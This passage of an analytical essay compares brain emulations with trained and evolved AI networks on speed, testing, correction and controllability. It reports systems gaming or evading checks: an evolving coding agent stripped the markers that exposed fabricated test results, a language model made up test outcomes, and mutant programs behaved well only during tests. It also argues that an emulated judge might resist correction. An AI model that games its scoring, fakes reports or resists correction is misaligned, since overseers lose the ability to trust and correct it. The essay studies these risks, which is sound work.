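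An emulation with good rules for how neurons fire, but none for how synapses change, might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then stop making sense, so nobody could employ it. One with slightly wrong learning rules might act like someone drunk or insane, in djbinder's comparison, and nobody would want to employ it either. Once researchers correct the last serious error, the emulation can do any desk job that the scanned person could do. Its technical quality may have risen only a little, but its economic value has gone from almost nothing to that of a skilled worker.

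A trained network too weak to write a sound legal argument may still translate a letter or sort email, so developers can sell each generation, and millions of people find its faults before the next one appears. An emulated mouse would have no comparable market. Neuroscientists would learn a lot from it, but lawmakers and the public would get little practice in dealing with emulated people.

Bostrom and Grace may both be right. Specialists could watch scans and animal emulations improve for decades, as Bostrom's view suggests, while everyone else felt the effects within a year or two. How much the specialists' warning helped would depend on whether governments acted on it before there was anything to regulate.

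### From one working emulation to many

Having enough computing power to run hundreds of emulations doesn't mean that hundreds will run at once. *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes how the first emulations might arrive. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid, runaway growth in an artificial mind's abilities.) Hanson imagines dozens of groups attempting emulation once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within ten years. Eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though perhaps too expensive to be worth hiring, and the news draws enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead of them.

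The leader then tries to make its emulation cheaper by simplifying it in many small ways, checking after each change that it is still sane. Hanson expects savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily and further savings to be much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted in the comments that engineers could save so much without understanding how the emulation worked. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. The $40,000 estimate already includes part of this saving because it assumes efficient code, so reducing the $55 figure for 2045 by all of Hanson's orders of magnitude would count that part twice.

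Selling emulations would take time too. Hanson allows months or years for regulators to approve them and for customers to reorganise their work. That delay would help in correcting faults even with a large overhang, because early buyers could report them while most of the spare chips were still being used for other things.

Carl Shulman answered on the same day, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, that the leading project wouldn't have to wait for customers. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can staff itself with copies of its own engineers, and the only limit on further research is computing power. He describes this with three quantities. Let $s$ be the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation's design, $h$ the amount of computing hardware, and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

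$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

The outcome depends on how $e$ rises with $s$. If $e$ is proportional to $s$, research effort doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If $e$ rises only with the square root of $s$, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. In both cases an overhang speeds up the start. How soon the process slows down depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, and Hanson and Shulman disagree about that. There is no direct evidence, since nobody has a human emulation to improve.

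Shulman imagines a national government giving the project a large share of the country's data centres, so that many millions of copies could run immediately. The memo's figures make that number look high for 2045. The stock of AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. If the world kept spending the same amount on chips and prices halved every two years, the world's entire stock in 2045 could run about 2.6 million. Running many millions would require more spending on chips or a more efficient emulation. With 1 percent of the 2045 stock, a government could still run tens of thousands of emulations, which would give a single project a large staff of loyal engineers.

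Cheaper computing would increase the number of emulations more easily than their speed. An emulation's chips have to stay in step, and djbinder calculates that above 100 times human speed each step would last less than a microsecond, which is about how long a signal takes to cross the network and return. In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman mentions workers thinking a thousand or a million times faster than people. Emulations that fast would need new kinds of chips, packed very close together, as well as cheaper ones. Even at five times human speed, 720 emulations would do 3,600 years of human work each year, more than a small team of overseers could read.

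### Earlier emulation, stored scans and stolen computers

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it happens sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. People who worry about a new technology usually want it to arrive later, to allow more time to prepare, but the overhang is a reason to want emulation sooner. This is an argument for speeding up neuroscience and scanning relative to chips. Slowing chip development would also work, but *Why early singularities are softer* doubts that anyone would want to do it.

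Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The likely benefit is variety, since greater numbers alone would seem an odd source of safety if having few emulations is safer. Scans from many people would let many different emulations start together, so the population wouldn't consist only of copies of one person or of a few people chosen by one company. The functional model might make this quite easy, since djbinder thinks that people's brains differ mostly in their wiring and that researchers might need to work out the rules only once.

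The two recommendations are in tension. If many brains are scanned before anyone understands them, the functional model arrives last, which lets a large overhang build up. The scans might also be useless if, for example, the functional model needed a molecule that nobody had recorded, because scanning destroys the brain and the information would be gone. Early scanning helps most if the functional model follows soon, while computing is still expensive.

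Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions also depend heavily on computer security. The argument from cost assumes that whoever runs an emulation has to pay for the chips. If owners can protect their computers, the number of emulations is limited by how many chips people are willing to buy, and emulation is comparatively safe. If intruders can easily take over computers, an emulation or its owner could run more copies without paying for chips, and Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

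An early emulation would be harder to run on stolen computers than a later one, as well as more expensive to run on legitimate ones. Its 20,000 chips would have to exchange signals within each step of 100 microseconds, in which time light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre. Chips scattered across the internet would be too far apart, so a thief would have to take over most of a large data centre, and its owner would notice. By 2045 the same emulation might fit on about 28 chips, if the whole fall in price came from chips becoming more powerful. A thief could hide the use of that many chips in the ordinary traffic of almost any data centre.

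Security also determines whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg judge that openness makes emulation safer if the computers running it are secure, and may make it more dangerous if they aren't. They see some grounds for expecting adequate security, so they tentatively favour open science and free software. But if security proved inadequate, nobody could take back a functional model that had already been published.

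## Whether a copied human mind is easier to trust and correct

Even if emulations arrived quickly and in large numbers, they might be safer than other artificial minds if they needed less correction. People who expect this usually rely on three claims, which they don't always distinguish: that we can predict an emulation because we know how people behave, that an emulation inherits human values, and that its operators can correct it when it goes wrong.

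Any of these can be true without the others. A violent man's relatives may predict his behaviour very well without being able to change it, and a kind person may have a breakdown that nobody foresaw.

### Predicting a copied person

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists better understanding as one possible safety benefit of whole brain emulation. He observes that people have long experience of what human minds can and can't do, but none of human-level AI. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) similarly think that AI modelled on the brain could have a familiar kind of intelligence that people already know how to deal with.

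This experience is most useful for judging what an emulation can do. An emulated accountant could probably do the original accountant's job, but would need months to learn Portuguese and couldn't design a nuclear reactor. djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, finds little value in such known limits, because engineers can build limits into an AI on purpose more easily than they can get them by copying a brain.

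Bostrom himself doubts that knowing what a mind can do today lets us predict how it will respond to modifications meant to make it more capable. He thinks an AI that careful programmers had designed to be understandable might be more predictable in that respect. His doubt still applies to emulation, but trained networks are not the understandable alternative he had in mind.

### Inheriting one person's values

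Bostrom also lists inherited motives as a possible benefit, since an emulation would at least be more likely to want what people want than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, his example of an unintended goal. But he warns that capturing someone's motives might require a very high-fidelity emulation, and that people can be selfish and cruel. He thinks it would be hard to foresee how even someone chosen for exceptional virtue would behave in alien circumstances, with greatly increased intelligence and a chance to dominate the world.

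Mineault and colleagues raise much the same objections. People wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, so a straightforward copy of the brain would have these weaknesses as well as the brain's strengths. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values. They recommend copying only selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation.

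Proponents of the selective approach acknowledge that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety. A model that includes only the chosen properties may omit a detail those properties depend on. This is probably the best reason to copy a whole brain, since the copy would include that detail, though it would also include the person's flaws, such as vanity and grudges.

An emulation inherits the values of one person, so calling them "human values" is misleading. Those values would include the person's wish to go on living and preference for their own side. After years as an emulation, the person might come to see other emulations as their own side.

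A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as an example of human values while designing other kinds of AI. According to the memo, there is little need for this, because language models already contain a rich picture of human values and researchers can interview people without a scan that kills them. One person may also be unrepresentative, so the project might have to scan many. An emulation could be most informative about what someone would value after years of reflection, but such reflection is also the hardest thing to emulate accurately and to check.

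### Fidelity from milliseconds to weeks

Both prediction and inheritance depend on how faithfully the emulation copies the brain, and an emulation can be faithful over a minute but not over a year. The memo separates the processes in a brain by how long they take.

| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | How a neuron responds to its inputs | Experiments have supported the equations for decades, though researchers disagree about how much detail a model needs |
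| Up to a few seconds | Brief strengthening and weakening of synapses | Standard models exist, and current plans for emulation include them |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in the strength of synapses | Models reproduce laboratory results, but may fail under natural brain activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | The least understood |

Signalling is also fairly robust. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Learning and mood are more delicate. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. djbinder therefore compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to the original person after taking a drug for a long time.

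The learning rules are hard to measure. Researchers would like to watch the same synapses in an intact brain for days, but the imaging methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain can be imaged only once. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. According to the memo, nobody has yet tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types.

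A scan might also miss something that affects character. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan to speed up emulation, suggests that recording the wiring may not be enough, because dozens of kinds of protein in a neuron's membrane probably affect how the neuron processes information. The scan would then also have to record how densely each kind is packed. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that software could instead work out the missing properties from each cell's type, if the brain has only a few hundred types and all cells of a type behave alike. But the COMT example suggests that people differ in ways that a standard cell type would hide. An emulation with standard cells might work well but have a slightly different personality from its original.

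How soon an error shows depends on whether it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a wrong rule makes an emulation a little more irritable each day, by an amount $\delta$. After $t$ days the change is

$$D_{\text{steady}} = \delta t$$

Random errors of the same size partly cancel, so the typical change is only

$$D_{\text{random}} = \delta\sqrt{t}$$

If friends notice a change of $30\delta$, the steady error shows after 30 days and the random one after 900.

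If an emulation becomes suspicious after a year, observers may not be able to tell whether its learning rules are faulty or it has reacted as the original person would have to a year in a data centre. Mineault and colleagues note that even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. Observers can't compare the emulation with the original person, because scanning destroys the brain. Comparing emulated mice and monkeys with living ones would reveal gross errors in learning, but probably not a slow loss of conscience.

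Wrong rules could also put an emulation into a state that no biological brain can enter, and experience with people would then not help predict its behaviour.

### Whether builders could cut corners

Supporters of emulation have argued that it tempts companies to neglect safety less than other kinds of AI do. A company building another kind of AI may move faster by neglecting safety, because a system with bad goals can be just as capable as one with good goals. Emulation, they argue, is nearly all-or-nothing, because the accuracy an emulation needs to work also preserves the original person's motives. A careless builder would produce something like a brain-damaged patient, which nobody would buy.

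This argument is good for errors in signalling, which soon make an emulation incoherent, but weaker for errors in learning. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might do excellent work for a day or a week before the errors built up. Its owner could save its state while it was working well and restore that state every night, so that the errors never had time to build up.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that creates an emulation, Emma, and keeps resetting her to her most productive states. For office work, the best state is one where she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. A real company could sell such a worker long before anyone had accurate learning rules. Some customers would then want an emulation that remembered last month's meetings, and the first company to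 let one run that long would have an advantage over more careful rivals.

Builders can also save money by making a less faithful copy. All but the highest of the memo's cost estimates depend on deleting weak synapses, and each deletion might remove a little of the original person's character. A buyer who wanted an emulation to prepare tax returns might accept that loss, much as people accept compressed music.

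The temptation is probably still smaller than with trained networks, because a badly damaged emulation is useless. But the errors that leave an emulation able to work are those that change it slowly, which are also the hardest to detect.

### Pausing, restoring, rerunning and editing

An emulation's operators could correct it in ways that no employer or doctor has ever been able to correct a person. They would also have a complete record of its activity, which neuroscientists can't get from a living brain. But they might not know how to interpret the record, so they would have to judge the emulation mainly by what it said and did.

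Pausing an emulation stops it from doing harm while people investigate. If they paused every copy, the emulations' influence would stop growing and the investigation could take as long as necessary. But pausing doesn't detect faults, so someone must already suspect one. It also doesn't stop a rival's emulations, and it works only if the operators know where all the copies are.

Restoring an emulation to a saved state undoes whatever has happened to it since, including trauma, gradual drift or recruitment by a stranger. But restoring it doesn't reveal what caused the problem. If the fault lies in the functional model or in the person's character, the restored emulation still has it and will probably go wrong again. The operators also need a state saved before the fault began. If a drift took six months to notice, last week's copy would already have drifted, and going back seven months would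 erase everything the emulation had learned in that time.

Rerunning a test on fresh copies is the most informative of these methods. A living person who turns down a bribe remembers the offer, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Operators could start 100 copies of an emulation from the same saved state and offer each one the bribe in slightly different words. If all 100 refused, the true acceptance rate in that situation would be below 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One hour of experience for each copy would cost between $800,000 and $4 million at the memo's central estimate.

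Testing copies of the same person in different circumstances can also help operators find out why a copy turns hostile. If every copy does so after three months, whatever its circumstances, they should suspect the functional model or the person, but if only the copies under a bullying supervisor do, they should suspect the supervisor.

The results apply only to situations like the ones tested. They also become less useful once the emulation knows about the testing, because each copy can work out that a chance to escape is probably a test. A patient copy with bad intentions would therefore behave well. Uncertainty about whether a situation is real could also deter an emulation from acting badly outside the laboratory, and Bradley and Saad describe developers who maintain this uncertainty on purpose. The deterrent fails when the emulation reaches a position that nobody could convincingly fake.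 For example, an emulation that had run a country's treasury for a year would have seen too many consequences of its decisions to believe it was still being tested.

Editing is the only one of these methods that could remove a fault from the mind. If the fault is a physical mistake, such as the wrong density of a receptor, engineers can correct it in the functional model and test a new copy. A fault of character is much harder to edit, because nobody knows which of 170 trillion synapses make someone vindictive. The operators could raise or lower a simulated chemical throughout the brain, as a psychiatrist does with a drug, but they would have to check what else changed. Mineault and colleagues suggest that methods for interpreting artificial networks might one day help people steer detailed brain models, but they call this speculative.

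Each edit also makes the scanned person's good reputation weaker evidence for trusting the emulation, because the emulation becomes less like that person. Later edits to make emulations smarter or more obedient raise the same problem on a larger scale.

### When correction wrongs the emulated person

According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg once switched off his office computer and realised that he was deleting a neural network he had been simulating. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing underfoot, but that a complex enough one might deserve care. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for treating emulated animals. BioEdge explains that, under this principle, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

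For a human emulation, the principle means treating it as a person. A short pause would then resemble a general anaesthetic, but a pause with no planned end would be hard to tell from death. Restoring yesterday's copy would erase a day of the emulation's life, while restoring a copy from ten years ago would destroy ten years of memories and friendships and the person it had become. The publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, lists as an open question what happens when someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running.

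Bradley and Saad argue that saving backups, so that nobody is lost for good, would avoid some wrongful destruction, but that the backups would be additional people who may be wronged. Someone must also decide when a changed emulation differs enough to need its own backup, and what finally happens to all the backups.

Emma suffers ten wrongs in Bradley and Saad's story. Among other things, OpenMind destroys her, deceives her about whether she has escaped, frightens her until she stops having unwanted thoughts, and confines her though she has done nothing wrong. OpenMind could claim self-defence, but Bradley and Saad reply that it knowingly created the danger and destroyed many early versions that couldn't have hurt anyone. They argue that the tests involve so many copies and years of experience that they would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that emulations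 have interests like ours.

Emma differs from the emulations most supporters have in mind. OpenMind builds her from an average of thousands of brains, and she goes through millions of years of confused experience before she can think clearly. A faithful copy of one adult would think clearly from the start and so avoid most of that suffering. Bradley and Saad also doubt that Emma could give informed consent, because the company shapes the mind that would be consenting and has to deceive it. An adult volunteer could consent before the scan, and could agree to some tests without knowing which ones or when.

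But the emulation might change its mind and ask its operators to stop the tests. If they agreed, they would lose much of their power to correct it, and if they refused, they would be holding an innocent person captive.

These wrongs also matter for safety, because they make the emulation's behaviour harder to interpret. Many decent people would try to escape from someone who deceived them and might erase them, so an emulation that tried to escape might be faulty or might be a perfect copy of a sane person. Legal protection would reduce the mistreatment but also slow correction. If restoring an earlier state required a court hearing, each round of correction could take months longer.

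### Judging people and inspecting networks

In the memo, djbinder questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than a trained network. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and he expects them to have put far more effort into designing and testing such models by the time emulation is possible. He adds that even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy, because its circumstances would be so unusual.

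Neural networks would lose part of their advantage in visibility once an emulation was running, because its operators would also have a complete record of its activity, though at first they would know almost nothing about how to interpret it. Testing each copy of the emulation would also cost far more, so developers could test a network in many more situations for the same money.

One argument for trusting a copied human mind more easily is that people have always judged one another. A 55-year-old candidate for emulation has decades of conduct that many people witnessed, some of it when the candidate had nothing to gain by behaving well. A record that long is hard to fake. A trained network may have passed a million tests, but it has no comparable record outside them.

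The reply is strongest for ordinary temptations. Someone who has handled other people's money honestly for 30 years will probably go on doing so. It is weaker for extraordinary power, because few candidates have ever held it. Our skill in judging people also depends on conditions that emulation removes, since we expect others to grow tired, to care what their neighbours think and to fear prison.

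A person's record shows what they did over a long life when the stakes were real, while tests can reproduce the particular job an artificial mind is about to do, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other. An emulation could have both, since its operators could test copies of a person with a good record, but only if they were willing to pay for the tests and to subject a person to them. Some of the evidence on how much testing achieves with trained networks is discouraging.

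### Whom to copy first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing the first person to upload with deciding what sort of god to have. They want someone who dislikes conflict, values close relationships and has been happy for a long time. From a standard list of ten kinds of human values, they favour concern for the welfare of all people and of people close to the candidate, and little interest in power. The candidate should also be a competent researcher aged between 21 and 65.

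Feygin and colleagues borrow from past projects in their procedure for choosing candidates. Like the first American astronauts, candidates would be volunteers and would train for a long period, which would let the team get to know them and give them time to withdraw. As in the Human Genome Project, the research staff could not take part, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the staff's families, and they advise against choosing candidates by popular election.

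One worry is that a donor might regret the decision after it was too late to switch the emulation off. The scanning methods now envisioned would kill the donor, so the emulation would be the one with regrets. Destructive scanning also affects who volunteers. Healthy people in their mental prime who agree to die for the project are likely to be unusual, and some may want the influence that being the first emulation would bring. Dying patients would give up less, but their illness or its treatment might have affected their brains.

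Dislike of conflict is a doubtful reason to choose someone for emulation. It makes an emulation less likely to start a fight, but also less likely to refuse an order from whoever owns its computers. If the danger is that the owners will use emulations against everyone else, a stubborn person may be safer to copy.

No choice of person to copy removes the risk that the emulation will slowly change. Feygin and colleagues think an emulation that can't die would probably become malicious at some point. That follows if the chance of turning malicious never falls to nearly zero. If the chance were 1 percent for each year of experience, to take an illustrative figure, it would be about 63 percent over 100 years. An emulation running at five times human speed would live those 100 years in 20 calendar years. Some people seem to become steadier with age, but choosing a good person reduces the risk mostly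 at the start, so the operators have to keep checking for as long as the emulation runs.

### A trusted judge, alone and powerful

Suppose a government scans the brain of a judge whose colleagues have trusted her for 30 years. It runs the emulation at five times human speed in a guarded data centre and gives it sole authority to approve or stop dangerous experiments.

Her old colleagues could confirm within days that the emulation reasons and jokes as she did, which would rule out gross errors in the copy. Predicting her later behaviour would be harder. She would live through five years in every calendar year, so a weekly call from her family would come once every five weeks for her. When she was a judge, other courts could overturn her decisions and newspapers could attack them. Nobody has observed a person who held that much power for years without a body or equals.

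Even if her values survive all this, she might conclude, after careful thought, that the ministers who appointed her were reckless and that handing back her authority would be wrong. She would then resist correction because of the conscience they chose her for. Most decent people believe they should sometimes disobey, so inheriting good human values doesn't make an emulation willing to accept correction.

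The government could test an emulated judge by secretly offering copies of her a chance to extend her powers. The copies would have to be recent, since tests on the original scan would reveal little about a judge who had since spent ten years in the job. If the tests went badly, the government could restore the trusted judge from the original scan, but she would lose everything she had learned in office. Short terms would limit how much she changed. Each term could begin with a fresh copy of the original scan, though the government would have to decide whether to retire, pause or delete the outgoing judge.

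Sharing the power would probably help more. Suppose five people each have a 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse the position, and any abuse needs the agreement of at least three. If their failings are independent, the chance that at least three would agree is about 0.9 percent. The protection is weaker if all five emulations share an error in the functional model or suffer from the same isolation. Five copies of one person would add very little protection, because an argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the others.

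## How far trained and evolved networks can be controlled

A trained network has no past life by which to judge its character, so its developers have to rely on tests. The main argument for pessimism is that tests can't establish what goal a network has, because training and selection act only on measured results, and several different goals can produce the same results in every test. On this argument, those goals lead to different behaviour once conditions change, and a capable system with the wrong goal will then pursue it competently.

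### Two rules with the same score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to study learning. They presented each network with a series of objects, and it had to learn from rewards and punishments which were safe to eat. They randomly changed which objects were safe in every generation, so that no network could inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their input. They did well because the researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second item.

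In a simplified version, one rule is to eat an item if it is food, and the other is to eat it if the previous item was poison. In the order food, poison, food, poison, both rules are right every time, and a million more items in that order wouldn't tell them apart. In the order food, food, poison, poison, the alternating rule refuses the second piece of food and eats the second poison. If the order is random, that rule is right only half the time, so its chance of getting ten items in a row right is

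$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

A small test with the items shuffled would therefore expose a rule that even a very large test in the original order can't. The researchers solved the problem this way, but only after they had noticed it.

A very large number of rules can fit the same set of tests. Suppose the right choice between two actions depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible situations. If the tests cover 1,000 of them, $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, rules pass every test but differ in the 24 untested situations. This count exaggerates the problem because training tends to produce simple rules rather than random ones. That helps when the intended rule is the simplest, but in the food experiment the alternating rule was much simpler than learning to recognise food.

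This example doesn't fully support the last step of the argument. A network that eats every second item fails when the order changes, and people can easily withdraw a system that fails so obviously. The dangerous case is a system that keeps its abilities and uses them for something else. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, a pessimistic essay on how companies train AI, defend the last step with a comparison. If developers rewarded a model for approaching red objects, hardly anyone would expect it to approach purple ones because purple was more natural to learn. Likewise, if deceiving its evaluators would earn a powerful model more reward than honest work, we should expect it to deceive them. The comparison is fair if deception does earn more reward during training. If both earn the same, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

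### Mutants that hid from a test

Selection can also favour systems that behave well only when tested. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused after every mutation, ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The mutants did not have to understand the test, since the system kept any that happened to stop copying during it.

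Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Programs evolved that randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could multiply faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking the copying rate of each family line in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Developers can do the same with an AI system only if they keep monitoring it after release and can still switch it off.

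Most of the other failures in the collection are cruder. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. Its version always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

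The editors chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't use them to estimate how often scores go wrong. Most also end well, because someone saw that the result was absurd and corrected the score. This fix doesn't work when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one by looking at it.

### Agents that edit their own code

Some newer systems use evolution to improve software built around a trained network. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent reads records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, adds it to an archive. The system then picks the next agent to modify from the archive, favouring agents with high scores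 and few offspring. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The language model proposed the mutations, which changed the tools and procedures around it but not its connection strengths.

The same team also tried the system on a safety problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes wrote that it had run a software test when it hadn't, and made up the result. To detect this, the agents' code marked every real use of a tool, and the researchers searched the model's own text for those markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as removing the invented results. Another scored 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, so the check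 could no longer detect invented results.

Anyone who chose by score alone would have picked the agent that cheated. The record of code changes made the trick easy to identify, which is an advantage of evolving readable code instead of billions of connection strengths. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code. Each agent faced only three tasks, so the experiment gives no useful estimate of how common such cheating is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let agents edit the procedure that generates new versions.

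### Contraception and human evolution

Pessimists often point to human evolution, the only process of selection on results known to have produced minds as capable as ours. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the online reply *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Among our ancestors, wanting sex led to much the same behaviour as wanting descendants. People later used their intelligence to have sex without having children.

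Quintin Pope criticises this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI suddenly becomes too capable for the methods that keep it under control.) He argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting the genome, which sets up a brain that then learns for itself. If a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one change to the genome. Gradient training has no such gap, because each step directly adjusts the connections that produce the behaviour.

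Pope also denies that contraception shows a finished mind going wrong in new conditions. People today learned their desires in modern surroundings, so he regards them as a separate training run of the same learning system rather than as ancient people moved to a modern city. This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence for the third step of the pessimists' argument.

It doesn't refute the first two steps, however, as another of Pope's examples shows. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he says that evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas AI researchers can penalise a network for unwanted behaviour. But they can do so only if the behaviour appears in training. If nobody thinks to include the equivalent of ice cream, training can't correct the network's response to it, just as evolution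 couldn't correct ours. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well developers can anticipate the situations that will matter.

Pope concludes that forecasters should stop citing evolution in predictions about the pace of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every comparison between AI and a process that we understand and that works differently. This objection seems right. Human evolution shows that selection on results can produce a capable mind that doesn't want those results, but it gives little evidence of how often gradient training will do so.

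### Differences that affect control

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a fairer comparison than humans. Breeders chose the animals' surroundings and which of them had offspring, much as developers choose training data and rewards. The resulting dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The paper acknowledges that such breeding wouldn't make a superintelligent dog safe, since it might replace people with owners it liked better.

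| | Candidates | Basis for each change | Who sets the score | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A whole population | Survival and reproduction | Nobody | Selection never stops |
| Selective breeding | A breeder's stock | Choice of parents | The breeder | Continues if animals breed |
| Evolved network | From about 30 copies to 10,000 or more | Scores of random variants | The developers | Usually stops |
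| Trained network | One network | A gradient for every connection | The developers | Usually stops |

Population size matters because each additional candidate might exploit a fault in the score. If one candidate in a thousand did, a population of 10,000 would almost certainly contain an exploit in its first generation, while a population of 30 would take about 100 generations to reach a 95 percent chance. Earlier researchers used 10,000 or more candidates even for small networks, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 to fine-tune language models with billions of connections. On an arithmetic puzzle, their method raised one model's accuracy from 10 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best gradient method they tried. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a few directions of change matter much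 in fine-tuning, which would explain why so few candidates are enough.

When a trained network gives a bad answer, developers can use the gradient to change each connection so that the answer becomes less likely, whereas someone evolving a network has to wait for a random variant that behaves better. In a comment on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, Nora Belrose says that her and Pope's optimism rests on this kind of direct access to a network's internals, and would apply even if AGI looked nothing like a language model. Evolution strategies fall in between, because developers can change every connection but have only overall scores to guide them.

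If the score is wrong, direct correction by gradient will push the network efficiently towards the wrong behaviour. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained with gradient methods tended to exploit a faulty reward unless the training included a penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies consistently behaved reasonably. They attribute this to evolution strategies averaging scores across slightly altered copies of a network. Suppose an exploit scores 10 but works in only one in ten copies, and honest behaviour scores 5 and works in nine out of ten. Their average scores are 1 and 4.5, so evolution strategies would favour honesty. Averaging gives no protection against an exploit that would work in almost every copy, such as deleting the answer files.

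Evolution strategies may also disturb behaviour that nobody is measuring. If $\theta_0$ is the list of connection strengths before fine-tuning and $\theta$ the list afterwards, the relative distance between them is

$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}$$

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this distance is 41 to 44 times greater with evolution strategies than with GRPO, the gradient method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 and finds that models gradually lost an earlier skill, although it tracked only one skill. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* suggests that much of the movement may have little effect on the reward. But a change that doesn't affect the reward for solving puzzles might affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request.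 Developers who evolve a network would be wise to repeat all their safety tests.

Developers set the score for both trained and evolved networks, whereas nobody set one for our ancestors. This is a large advantage if developers choose a good score and keep control of it. The agent that removed the markers in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment in effect took over part of its own scoring.

Developers also lose some of this control when they release a system. Its connection strengths usually stay fixed after that, but companies decide which models to keep and customers decide which to use. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that aliens produced by natural selection would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive. A market could put similar pressure on AI systems by favouring whatever keeps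 customers or wins resources. But developers can retrain a network in days, while natural selection would need many generations to make people less willing to use contraception.

### Narrow training with broad effects

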